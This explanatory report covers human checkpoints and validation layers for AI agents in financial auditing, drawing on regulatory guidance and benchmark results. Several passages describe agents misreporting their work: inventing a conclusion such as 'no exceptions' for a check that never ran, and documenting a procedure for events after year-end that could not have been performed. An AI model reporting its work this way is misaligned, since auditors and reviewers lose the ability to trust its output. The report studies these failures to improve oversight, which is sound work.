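# Human checkpoints and validation layers for AI agents in financial auditing: where they sit and whether they catch errors

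## How an audit is done and reviewed, and what AI agents do in it

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules in all material respects. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot go through the company's records themselves. In 2025 and 2026, the largest audit firms began to hand parts of the work to AI agents. An agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. It uses tools to work toward a goal over several steps, with some freedom in how it proceeds.

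Agents make mistakes, so firms place checks between an agent's output and the audit opinion. Some are validation layers, which are components separate from the agent, made of fixed rules or another AI model, that test its output before anyone uses it. Others are human checkpoints, defined points where a person reviews the agent's intermediate work or decides whether and how it proceeds. Whether these checks are good enough depends partly on what counts as an error in an audit and on how much checking audit teams did before they used agents.

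### What the auditor is looking for

A misstatement is a difference between what a financial statement reports and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if its size or nature could reasonably affect the decisions of people who use the statement. The audit team sets a materiality figure during planning. In a company with £200 million of revenue, a £40,000 error would usually fall well below that figure, but a £40,000 bribe might still be material because of its nature.

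The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), applies the same standard to AI tools. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) bases the tolerance for faulty output on how much human review follows and how the team uses the output, "noting that audits provide reasonable, not absolute, assurance". Any audit can miss an error, with or without AI, so it would be unfair to expect an AI check to be perfect.

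Auditors break the accounts down into assertions, the claims that management makes, openly or by implication, when it publishes a number. For sales, the international standards use these among others:

- Occurrence: the recorded sale took place.
- Completeness: every sale that belongs in the accounts is there.
- Accuracy: the amount is right.
- Cut-off: the sale sits in the right accounting period.
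- Classification: the sale sits in the right account.

The American list groups them a little differently. Accuracy, for instance, falls under "valuation or allocation". But the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the audits of US-listed companies, lets auditors use another set if it is good enough to identify the types of misstatement that could arise. This rule is in *AS 1105*, the board's standard on audit evidence.

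### One procedure from start to finish

A hypothetical manufacturer has 3,000 sales contracts in the year to 31 December, many of which bundle a machine with two years of maintenance. Accounting rules require the company to split each bundle, recording the machine's price as revenue when the customer takes control of it and the maintenance fee gradually over the two years.

The audit team starts by assessing risk. It learns that the sales staff earn bonuses on December sales and that the finance department splits the bundles by hand, so cut-off and accuracy look risky. The team can respond with tests of controls, which examine whether the company's safeguards against error work, or with substantive procedures, which examine the numbers themselves. Reading contracts and comparing them with the ledger is a substantive procedure.

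Next the team chooses which contracts to read. Under AS 1105 it can test all of them, pick specific ones, or draw a sample, and the choice limits what it may conclude. If it finds 3 wrong in a properly drawn sample of 60, it can estimate the error in all 3,000. If it picks the 60 riskiest instead, the PCAOB does not allow it to project the result to the other 2,940, so it needs other evidence for those.

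For each chosen contract, the auditor then compares the signed document, the delivery note, the invoice and the bank receipt with what the company recorded. An auditor who starts from the ledger and looks for a contract behind each entry can find recorded sales that never happened, but not sales that the company left out. According to the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian guidance on responding to risk, substantive procedures may be best for testing whether recorded revenue occurred, and tests of controls for testing whether all revenue was recorded. Where the risk is high, the auditor may also ask the customer to confirm the contract's terms.

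Suppose a contract is worth £900,000, with £600,000 for the machine and £300,000 for maintenance. The company recorded the full £900,000 in December, but the delivery note is dated 4 January, and under the contract the customer takes control on delivery. None of the £900,000 belongs in that year, so revenue is overstated by the full amount, which is a cut-off error. If the machine had arrived on 28 December, the company would have been right to record the £600,000, but nearly all of the £300,000 would still have been an error. An auditor who only compared the contract total with the invoice would have found no error in either case.

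The auditor records in a workpaper how the team chose the contracts and what it inspected, found and concluded. The team adds the error to a running list, which it compares with materiality before signing. It should also ask how many other December sales have January delivery notes. The workpapers together make up the audit file.

Audit evidence is the information an auditor relies on to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management. The PCAOB distinguishes the quantity of evidence (sufficiency) from its quality (relevance and reliability), and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and asking the company's staff is never enough on its own. Original documents are more reliable than scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over the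 conversion. This matters more now that a model may read every contract as converted text.

A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from outsiders and gave to the auditor, such as a bank statement. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over it. The paragraph is part of the amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which the PCAOB adopted to reduce the risk that auditors using such analysis sign off without enough evidence. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

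### Who reviewed the work before AI

The preparer, often someone in the first years of the job, performs the test and writes the workpaper. A manager reads the workpaper and writes review notes, which the preparer has to clear. The engagement partner, who ranks above the manager, is responsible for the audit and the report. In audits of listed companies and some others, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team looks at the most significant judgments before the firm issues its opinion.

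In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1201* governs this chain. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team did and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner can get help but remains fully responsible, and must personally review enough documentation to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the report. In 2024 the PCAOB clarified the partner's duty of professional care in supervision and review. According to the SEC (the US securities regulator), the same package cut the time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14.

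The international counterpart is ISA 220 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* page, it applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. Countries adopt its text into their own rules, as the Philippines did with the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021). ISA 220 requires the partner to be "sufficiently and appropriately involved throughout the audit engagement" to judge whether the significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. Audit Assistant's *Quality Standards An Outline of ISA 220 revised* says the partner must personally read the documentation on significant matters and judgments, the financial statements, and the auditor's report before dating it.

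The work passes through four people, but if the preparer misreads the delivery date on a single contract, realistically only the manager has a chance to notice. The manager may open the delivery note or may only read the preparer's description of it. Unless the matter is significant, the partner is likely to see a summary such as "60 contracts tested, no exceptions". The quality reviewer is even further removed from individual contracts. Under *ISQM 2*, the international standard for that role, the review is not meant to evaluate whether the entire engagement complies with the standards.

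The chain also assumes that the preparer is a person. ISA 220 defines the engagement team as partners, staff and "any other individuals who perform audit procedures", and under AS 1201 the amount of supervision depends partly on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. Supervisors know roughly what a second-year associate gets wrong. An agent counts as a resource rather than a team member, and ISA 220 makes the partner responsible for using resources appropriately. In November 2026 the IAASB began publishing its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* on how to apply its quality rules to AI tools. The series adds no requirements, and the part on use and oversight within an engagement is not due until April or May 2027.

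The IAASB (2026) is also revising ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, and released a proposed revision on 5 August 2026 together with two related standards. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) include a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board kept the rules general instead of writing them for particular technologies. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's work plan (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. Until then, auditors who follow the international standards use agents under the current ISA 500, which was written before those agents existed.

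### What an agent is made of

The FRC considers a system agentic if it can pursue a goal across several steps without human instruction at each one. Such a system relies mainly on four parts.

The orchestrating model is an LLM that interprets the goal, proposes the steps and combines the results. A workflow engine, which is ordinary software, tracks the job's progress, calls the next component, fills in the prompts (the written instructions to the model) and handles failures. Retrieval fetches relevant passages, from a contract or an accounting standard, and gives them to the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Tools do what language models do badly or cannot do alone, such as computing a total, querying a ledger or sending an email. Designers decide how much freedom the orchestrating model gets, from drawing up its own work programme to following steps fixed in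 advance.

One of the FRC's illustrative examples is close to the fixed end and covers the same job as the invented manufacturer's audit. The tool first splits the contracts into numbered passages so that every later statement can cite its source. An LLM then extracts content that may signal risk. Some of this content, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term, needs no interpretation. The tool evaluates other content separately, using a different prompt for each question, such as whether a bundle contains distinct obligations or whether control passes over time. A calculator uses the findings to give each contract a risk score, and a human auditor tests every contract above a set score. The audit file records the use of the tool, the contracts selected, the risk indicators found and the testing done.

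If the model overlooks the maintenance clause in the £900,000 contract at the extraction step, the evaluation step has no clause to evaluate, the score may come out too low, and the contract may never reach an auditor. In the FRC's example, the firm relies on testing before release, on auditors checking that the overall result fits what they know of the company, and on their staying alert for signs that the tool has sorted badly. It does not require anyone to review the tool's sorting contract by contract. That can be a reasonable design, since traditional selection also leaves most contracts unread, but it depends heavily on the tests before release.

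### What agents do in audits in 2026

Audit firms are adopting agents quickly, and most public information about their use comes from the firms themselves. Alkan (2026), in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, reports that EY added agents in April 2026 to Canvas, the platform it uses for about 160,000 audits a year. They help assign tasks, raise review notes, initiate requests to the client and answer questions about the engagement with references to sources. Agents that gather evidence and draft workpapers were due later in the year, and EY expects agents to support all audit activities by 2028. KPMG has built agents into its Clara platform. Deloitte launched an agent platform called Zora in 2025, and PwC says it will have an end-to-end, AI-integrated process in place for audits of calendar year 2026.

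Most of EY's early tasks are coordination, where a mistake such as a clumsy request to a client wastes time. The firms are now adding work in which a mistake can put an error into the audit file, such as reading a delivery note and writing "no exception" in the workpaper. EY's *Agentic AI*, a promotional article, describes a possible system that takes in the client's transactions daily, reconciles them, flags anomalies, requests evidence and escalates "only unresolved items to the audit team". (Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a person, or from a junior to a more senior person.) Which items people see would then depend on what the agent treats as resolved.

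The work of junior staff, at the bottom of the review chain, changes most. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that they will increasingly judge machine-generated findings instead of doing the reconciliations and document reviews that used to train them. They may end up reviewing work they have never done themselves, which is a reason to worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny.

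### Measuring whether a check works

Two numbers describe how well any check performs, whether the checker is a rule, a model or a person. The detection rate is the share of errors that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags.

Say an agent reads 1,000 contracts and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer goes through all 1,000 results, with this outcome:

| | Agent was wrong | Agent was right |
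|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 15 | 49 |
| Reviewer passes it | 5 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The detection rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at that low rate, only 15 of the 64 flags mark real errors, because correct items far outnumber wrong ones. Somebody has to check the other 49, and a reviewer who keeps finding false alarms may start approving items without checking them properly.

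Accuracy, the share of items on which the reviewer was right, is very misleading here. This reviewer was right on 946 contracts, or 94.6%, but a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have been right on 980, or 98%, with a detection rate of zero. The detection rate can also mislead, because it counts every error equally. If the £900,000 contract is among the five errors missed, correcting fifteen typing errors does little to make up for it.

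A sign-off in the audit file shows that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer opened the contract or skimmed the agent's summary, and the two could have very different detection rates. A firm cannot work out the detection rate from its ordinary files because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Measuring it requires knowing the right answers beforehand, usually by planting errors or redoing the work independently.

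Before any team uses an agent, the firm should have put it through certification, its process for testing and approving an audit tool for a stated use. Certification examines the tool, while the other layers act on each output. A typical output would meet them in this order, though firms can leave some out or arrange them differently:

1. Rule-based checks, in which fixed code tests the output's format, arithmetic and citations.
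2. A second AI model, which reviews the first one's work.
3. A confidence threshold, the level of estimated certainty below which the output is escalated instead of accepted.
4. A human checkpoint, while the agent is still partway through the job.
5. Review of the finished output by the team member who would once have prepared it.
6. Review by the manager, the engagement partner and, where the rules call for one, the engagement quality reviewer.

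## The errors agents make in audit work

According to the FRC, an AI tool can damage an audit in three ways. Its output can be deficient. The auditor can misuse sound output, for instance by mistaking a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looking for other obligations. Or the firm's methodology can allow a use of the tool that falls short of auditing standards, however good the output. Validation layers mostly deal with deficient output and do little about an auditor who misreads a correct answer.

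The FRC lists five types of deficiency in what a language model produces. The examples below are hypothetical and use the manufacturer's £900,000 contract, whose delivery note is dated 4 January:

- Hallucination, information that the model has made up: the workpaper cites a delivery note of 28 December, and no such note exists.
- Omission, the absence of something that belongs in the output: the contract summary leaves out the maintenance clause.
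- Distortion, a misrepresentation of meaning, emphasis or implications: the contract passes control to the customer on delivery, and the summary has it passing on dispatch.
- Faulty reasoning, an unsupported or illogical conclusion: the agent reads the January date correctly and still puts the revenue in December, because the invoice is from December.
- Inconsistency, a conflict within the output or with earlier output: the testing sheet lists an exception and the conclusion reads "no exceptions".

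A reviewer can spot inconsistencies, and perhaps faulty reasoning, from the workpaper alone. To find the other errors, the reviewer has to open the contract or the delivery note. Omissions are probably the hardest to find, because nothing in the workpaper indicates what is missing.

Some deficient output starts with the auditor. In two of the FRC's examples, the model may have followed its instructions perfectly. In the first, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool sets its priorities using information that is no longer true. In the second, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one by one and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment is too favourable.

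### How errors spread inside an agent

An agent can go wrong in more places than a single model answering a single question. The orchestrating model is the most exposed, because the other components act on its output. The FRC gives an example of failure for each of the orchestrating model's jobs. It can leave out part of the goal when interpreting it, design a work programme through faulty reasoning whose steps will never reach the goal, or invent a conclusion when combining results and attribute it to another component. On a long job, the system may also repeatedly compress the original instruction to save space, until the model is working towards something slightly different from what the auditor asked for.

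The invented conclusion is a particular problem for reviewers. The final workpaper might contain the sentence "date check completed, no exceptions" when the check never ran. A reviewer who believes that a separate component has already compared the dates has less reason to compare them again.

Errors can also come from the way components combine, even if each one looks fine in isolation. The FRC names three such risks:

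- Amplification: a small error grows as later steps build on it. An agent might misread one standard-form contract and then apply that reading to 400 others on the same form.
- Information distortion: the meaning shifts as information passes through several steps, although every component does its job. "Control passes on delivery unless the customer rejects the machine within 30 days" becomes "control passes on delivery" in a summary, and then "delivered, control passed" in a table.
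- Interface failure: components do not communicate as intended. A British delivery note dated 12/01 means 12 January, but a component that expects American dates will read it as 1 December, and a cut-off error disappears.

Testing each component separately would not reveal the distortion in the second example, because no component has failed.

### Wrong sources and wrong accounts

The FRC gives no figures for any of this. The closest figures on what agents get wrong come from financial analysis, where agents answer questions from company filings. This work involves much of the same reading and calculating as auditing.

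Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, examined a public dataset of 357 recorded agent runs, known as trajectories, which include the agent's tool calls as well as its answer. Of these, 190 ended in a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues sorted the 190 by the earliest cause of the error:

| Category | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
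| Financial-model fidelity | Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Mismatched entity, unit, metric or basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Temporal integrity | Wrong, outdated or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Accounting integrity | Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

In one run, the agent was asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It queried a table of total income before tax instead of the one for income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had grown by 65.6%. Redoing the calculation would not have corrected the error, because the agent had started from the wrong table.

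In other runs, agents had the right figures but described them incorrectly. One agent calculated that Citibank's pension expense would change by −27 + 21 = −6, but reported a $6 million increase. Another found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority.

The shares in the table are uncertain because a single LLM call assigned each label and no person validated them. Each run also got only one label, so a run that began with the wrong table and later included an arithmetic mistake counts only as a source error. The 1.1% may therefore understate how often agents miscalculate. But even if a third of the 145 source errors belonged in other categories, source errors would still make up about half of the total.

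Guan and colleagues expect their categories to apply beyond this dataset, partly because the categories resemble the assertions that auditors test. This is plausible, but they have not tested this on audit work.

A wrong source can be hard to notice when the number itself is genuine. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "right number, wrong account" and gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, and it answered 256. That number appears in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. An auditor who checks each number against its source document would find the 256 and might well accept it.

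Zhu and colleagues judge each number twice. The value check asks whether its digits and arithmetic match the cited source. The binding check asks whether the number refers to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. If V is 1 when a number passes the value check and B is 1 when it passes the binding check (and each is 0 otherwise), the error rate over N numbers is:

rate = (1/N) × Σ V(1 − B)

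Only a number that passes on value and fails on binding adds to the sum. The measure also counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Zhu and colleagues ran three agents on 540 questions, with these rates:

| Share of checked numbers that are "right number, wrong account" | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
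| Investment managers' shareholdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| All questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

On ordinary financial statements, which are closest to audit work, the two stronger agents rarely made this mistake. The mistakes were concentrated in shareholdings, especially in totals for a group of affiliated managers, where fewer than half of the numbers passed the binding check. To get such a total right, an agent has to know which affiliates to include, and the rule for that is not printed next to the number. Auditors deal with similar cases, such as a subsidiary's balance that someone could mistake for the group's.

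These rates depend a lot on the scoring software. When Zhu and colleagues fixed bugs in it, Claude's pass rate on binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, though its answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst then checked a sample of 360 numbers against the filings. Weighted to the full set, the analyst's labels gave a binding pass rate of 88.0%, compared with 90.6% from the software, so the final scores seem roughly right, perhaps slightly too high. The agents also used a basic search tool that often failed to retrieve everything they needed. This explains some of the errors on shareholdings, and an agent with better search might make fewer of them.

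### Results on audit tasks

AuditBench, one of the first tests built for auditing, dates from June 2025, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired 371 financial statements from S&P 500 companies with synthetic transaction records. They then had GPT-4 insert errors: a missing row, a wrong number, a redundant row, or a row in the wrong category, such as accounts payable listed among the assets.

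Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to decide whether a statement was correct, identify the type of error and the faulty entry, explain how to fix it, cite the relevant accounting standard and produce a corrected table. Both models distinguished correct statements from faulty ones every time. On statements with a single error, GPT-4 named the type in 89.9% of cases and the entry in 73.7%, but its top choice of accounting standard was right in only 26.2%. GPT-4 completed every stage correctly in 4.1% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2.5%.

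The perfect detection score is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do in real audits, because GPT-4 had generated the transaction records and inserted the errors, with people checking the results. Panda (2026) also points out in *FinVerBench* that AuditBench does not vary the size of the errors systematically. AuditBench therefore cannot show whether a model that notices a £4 million discrepancy would notice one of £40,000.

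AuditBench scores for newer models do not appear to have been published. The best current evidence comes from *FinancialAuditBench*, a more realistic test by Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the company Modus Audit. They created files for six fictional companies, averaging 179 documents each, and gave agents 45 workpapers to complete. The agents received the audit plan, the assessed risks and a template listing the procedures, much as a junior auditor would. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the reference answers, and grading covered about ten points per workpaper.

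Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the eleven models. It satisfied 95.8% of the grading points on average, but got every point right in only 69.2% of its attempts. With ten points per workpaper and a 4% chance of error on each, about a third of workpapers would contain at least one error if the errors fell at random. A firm using a model that is 96% correct on average should therefore still expect errors in many of its files.

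The results also varied from one attempt to the next. Huang and colleagues ran each task eight times, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44.4% of the tasks. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will complete the same task correctly next time.

The type of work mattered even more. Averaged over all the models, agents fully passed 94.5% of attempts at testing whether the journal entries were complete, but only 7.6% on revenue and 4.2% on accounts receivable, the money that customers owe. These averages include models much weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, which satisfied 87.6% of the points on revenue and 89.4% on receivables. Even so, revenue was among the areas where agents did worst, and it was where the manufacturer's risk lay.

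Most of the models ran at a medium reasoning setting. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 43.6% to 71.1%, while the average cost per workpaper rose from about $3 to $8. A firm can therefore gain some reliability by spending more. Huang and colleagues report no human pass rate for comparison because too few auditors completed the workpapers. A workpaper that passes may still contain errors, since the grading covers only selected points.

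When auditors compared the agents' work with the reference workpapers, they found four recurring problems:

- An agent added information without considering its effect elsewhere, for example by putting figures in a table that should not have counted towards the column total.
- It gave up too early. One agent looked at a schedule of shipments around year-end, did not find the detail it needed and concluded that the detail was unavailable, though the full shipping log contained it.
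- It relied on weak evidence, such as checking receivables against the client's own report of cash received instead of the bank statement.
- It filled a gap instead of leaving an item open. Asked to examine events after year-end, for which the files held no information, an agent documented work on transactions from during the year.

Huang and colleagues do not count how often each problem occurred. All four can occur in a tidy workpaper with correct arithmetic, so to catch them, a reviewer would need to know what evidence should have been there.

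### Misclassified misstatements

After finding a misstatement, an auditor must decide what sort it is and whether it matters. The audit team, or its agent, can make an error here by putting the misstatement in the wrong class. This differs from the classification errors in AuditBench, where the company has put an item in the wrong part of its accounts.

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) suggests distinguishing three classes of misstatement. Factual misstatements are beyond doubt, such as revenue booked in December for a machine delivered in January. ACCA's *Evaluation of misstatements* gives the example of a listed company that fails to disclose its earnings per share. Judgmental misstatements arise when the auditor considers management's judgment unreasonable, for example on how much of a bundle's price to allocate to maintenance. Projected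 misstatements are the auditor's best estimate of the error in a whole population, based on a sample.

Confusing these classes can change the outcome of the audit. Suppose the manufacturer's 3,000 contracts are worth £150 million, and a properly drawn sample of 60 is worth £3 million. The auditor finds three errors that together overstate revenue by £24,000, or 0.8% of the sample's value. Projected to all the contracts, the overstatement is £1.2 million, which exceeds materiality of £1 million. If an agent records the three errors as isolated factual misstatements, the running list shows only £24,000 and the team misses the problem.

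An agent could also classify a judgmental difference as factual, or a factual one as judgmental. If it classifies a clear cut-off error as judgmental, management can more easily dispute an error that is not in doubt.

The auditor must then decide whether the uncorrected misstatements are material, considering their size, nature and circumstances, both individually and together. Before that, the auditor may leave "clearly trivial" items off the list, but these must be far below the materiality threshold, and any item in doubt goes on the list. An agent that dropped everything below materiality would make a serious mistake, because forty errors of £30,000 would each fall below a threshold of £1 million but total £1.2 million.

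No published study seems to measure how often agents misclassify misstatements among these classes or misjudge materiality. The closest figures are for fraud, from *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026). It gave models descriptions of misconduct from US enforcement cases and asked them to choose among five patterns, such as improper revenue timing or manipulated estimates. GPT-5.5, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, chose correctly in 52.2% of 295 cases. Always answering "revenue timing" would have scored 37%. Some cases fit several patterns but the answer key accepts only one, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

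In another task, models read passages in which management discussed the company's results, and judged whether each was misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, but GPT-5.5 flagged only 4.1% of them, and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, flagged 24.5%. The models saw only the passages and not the later corrections that revealed what they had left out, so a human reader might also have found little to object to. The result does suggest that an agent will miss this kind of fraud if it reads management's explanations without other evidence. Because none of the passages was honest, the test does not measure the false alarm rate.

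### Fabricated evidence

People use "fabricated evidence" for several different failures by an AI system, and each needs a different check. (A client's forged invoice is another matter.)

An agent may cite a document that does not exist, such as an invented delivery note. A reviewer can catch this by looking for the file. An agent may also attribute an invented clause to a real contract. A reviewer can search the contract for the clause, though errors in a scanned copy may make a genuine quotation look false. Finally, an agent may accurately quote a real document that does not support its claim, such as a delivery note for a different machine. This citation would pass both of the simpler checks, so the reviewer has to read the note and understand what it proves.

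No audit-specific rate appears to exist for any of these. Guan and colleagues counted source errors, but that category includes missing and wrong evidence as well as unsupported claims, and they did not count inventions separately. Their checking system uses a language model to pick out supporting quotations and discards any that do not appear in the evidence, but they do not publish the number discarded.

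Evidence from financial analysis gives some indication of how often agents cite real sources that do not support their claims. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether each cited source was authoritative and supported both the number and its meaning. This check failed for 7.6% of the numbers from Claude Opus 5.5, 6.8% from GPT-6 Astra and 21.9% from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Many of these failures are errors described earlier. For example, if an agent presents one firm's 256 shares as the group's total, the filing it cites does not support the claim.

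The workpaper on events after year-end falls somewhere in between. Its transactions came from the client's files, so a search for invented documents or quotations might find nothing. But it presents them as the result of a procedure the agent could not have performed, because the information for the period after year-end was missing.

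## Where human checkpoints sit in an agent's work

The value of a human check depends a lot on when it happens. Suppose the agent working on the manufacturer's £900,000 contract takes the delivery date from the wrong document. An auditor who sees the date before the agent compares it with the year-end can fix it in a minute. If the auditor sees only the finished workpaper, the agent has already based a conclusion on the wrong date, and somebody has to trace that conclusion back to its source.

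Hardly anyone in the profession proposes leaving people out of audits. Participants at the IAASB's technology roundtables expected agents to run audits from end to end eventually, but still called human-in-the-loop oversight "non-negotiable" (IAASB, 2026). The FRC defines a human in the loop broadly, as a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it is running. That includes both an auditor who types one instruction and one who reopens all 3,000 contracts.

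### Review and oversight

The FRC's March 2026 guidance distinguishes review, in which a person examines the agent's final output, from oversight, in which a person steps in while the agent is still working. Oversight takes place at checkpoints, which the FRC calls "control points", where the person reads an intermediate output, authorises the agent to continue or take a particular action, or chooses what it does next.

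The distinction hardly matters with an ordinary chatbot, because the auditor prompts each action and can read each result. But an agent may take dozens of steps after a single instruction, and the auditor may see none of them.

A reviewer should ask whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with itself, whether it suits its intended use, and whether it fits what the reviewer knows about the company. Sometimes this means forming an independent view. The reviewer may have to read the source to check a summary, or identify risks of material misstatement without the agent's help to check its list of them. The FRC does not say whether reviewers should list the risks themselves before or after reading the agent's list. Doing it before seems safer, because omissions are hard to spot in a workpaper and probably harder for someone who has just read a plausible list.

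The main advantage of oversight is that it can stop an error before later steps build on it. If an agent misreads one standard-form contract and applies that reading to 400 others, an auditor who checks the reading at the start prevents all 400 errors. Checking any of those contracts at the end could also reveal the mistake, but the team would then have to redo them all.

A person at a checkpoint sees only part of the agent's work. The agent can extract a clause accurately and then lose its meaning two steps later, when it shortens the clause for a table. Someone still has to compare the final output with the source documents.

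### What makes an agent stop

A checkpoint needs a trigger. The FRC names three possible triggers in its general guidance, and its contract-review example adds escalation by the agent. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Trigger | In the manufacturer's audit | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate output is ready | An auditor checks the extracted delivery terms before the agent compares any dates | Errors in the later steps |
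| An action needs authorising | The agent has drafted an email asking a customer to confirm the contract's terms | Bad reasoning that leads to no such action |
| A set time or amount of activity has passed | An auditor looks at the results after every 200 contracts | Errors that the auditor does not happen to look at |
| The agent escalates | The agent cannot tell whether control passes on delivery or on acceptance | Errors that the agent does not recognise as doubtful |

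Designers set the first three triggers in advance, but escalation depends on the agent. An agent that confidently misreads 12/01 as 1 December instead of 12 January has no reason to escalate.

The FRC treats the placement of checkpoints as a matter of professional judgment. The firm should consider which errors are most likely, whether a person at that point could do anything about them, and how much harm they would cause if nobody noticed. Testing can help by showing which components are weak. Huang and colleagues found that agents did far better at checking whether journal entries were complete than at revenue or receivables. A firm that saw the same pattern in its own tests would have good reason to put most of its checkpoints in the revenue work.

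### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

Auditors read the minutes of board meetings for signs of risk, such as a lawsuit or the planned sale of a factory. In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, a firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes and points the auditor to the parts that matter most.

The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages and then works in three stages, each with its own prompt. It first summarises each meeting. It then looks for themes across the whole year, because three brief mentions of a customer paying late may mean a lot together even if each means little alone. Finally, it combines the results. The prompts instruct the model to include a matter if in doubt, to add nothing that is not in the minutes, and to cite the passage behind each statement.

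After these steps, the firm's methodology still requires the auditor to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. They must also look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what the team already knew or affects the risk assessment.

The FRC says the summary is useful even though someone still reads the minutes, because it helps auditors focus their time and may bring up something they would have missed. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex system that might have been good enough to make reading the minutes unnecessary. It doubted that current models could deliver that quality consistently, and it judged that having someone read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain enough confidence.

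Having a person read the source seems reasonable for a year of board minutes, which takes one person about a day. It is also the only dependable way to find what the summary left out. But the FRC notes that the firm tolerates more errors from the tool than it otherwise would, because a person reads the source. If auditors start to skim the minutes because the summary reads well, the firm will be relying on a tool that it approved to a lower standard.

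### Contract review: nobody checks each contract

In the FRC's second example, a tool scores sales contracts for risk and sends those above a threshold to auditors for testing, but nobody checks how it sorted each contract.

In this design, human checkpoints occur only when the agent escalates. Its prompts instruct it to ask for human judgment if it is not confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it. The firm gives auditors criteria for deciding these cases. Before releasing the tool, the firm also tests whether the agent escalates deliberately ambiguous contracts.

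Suppose the tool scores 150 of the manufacturer's 3,000 contracts above the threshold and escalates another 40. People look at those 190 contracts, and nobody opens the other 2,810. Suppose also that 100 contracts have a revenue problem. If 80 of them are among the 150 above the threshold and 5 are among the 40 escalated, the other 15 go unread.

The auditors will soon notice that 70 of the 150 selected contracts were fine, but they will learn much less about the 15 that the tool missed. The FRC's example asks them to watch for signs of bad sorting, and they can see which risk indicators the tool found in each contract. If a selected contract contains a refund clause that the tool did not list, the tool may have overlooked refund clauses in other contracts too. This evidence is indirect, and it depends on the auditor noticing the omission.

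The case for the arrangement is that the tool only chooses which contracts people will test and does not decide whether the revenue is right. According to the FRC, the assurance from such a procedure depends on how well the selection picks out risky contracts and how thoroughly auditors test them. Other procedures on the same revenue add to that assurance. The firm can therefore decide how much assurance it needs in total, allow for what the other procedures provide, and work out how good the selection has to be. It then compares the tool with other ways of picking risky contracts, adjusts for the extraction errors it saw in testing, and sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the risky contracts but gives the auditors more work.

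The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate a greater chance of faulty output if the audit as a whole is safer. If an older selection method would have found 50 of the manufacturer's 100 problem contracts, a tool that leads auditors to 85 is an improvement, even though it makes mistakes that no person reviews.

Another advantage is that the tool's performance in testing is a good guide to its performance in use, because people rarely intervene. The minutes tool's performance is harder to predict because it depends on how carefully each auditor reads.

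All of this depends on the firm having tested the tool on contracts like those it will be used on. Lowering the threshold will not catch every missed contract, because a contract scores zero if the model overlooked its only warning sign. The FRC identifies overestimating the tool as the main way this method could fall short of auditing standards, because the firm would believe it had more assurance than it did.

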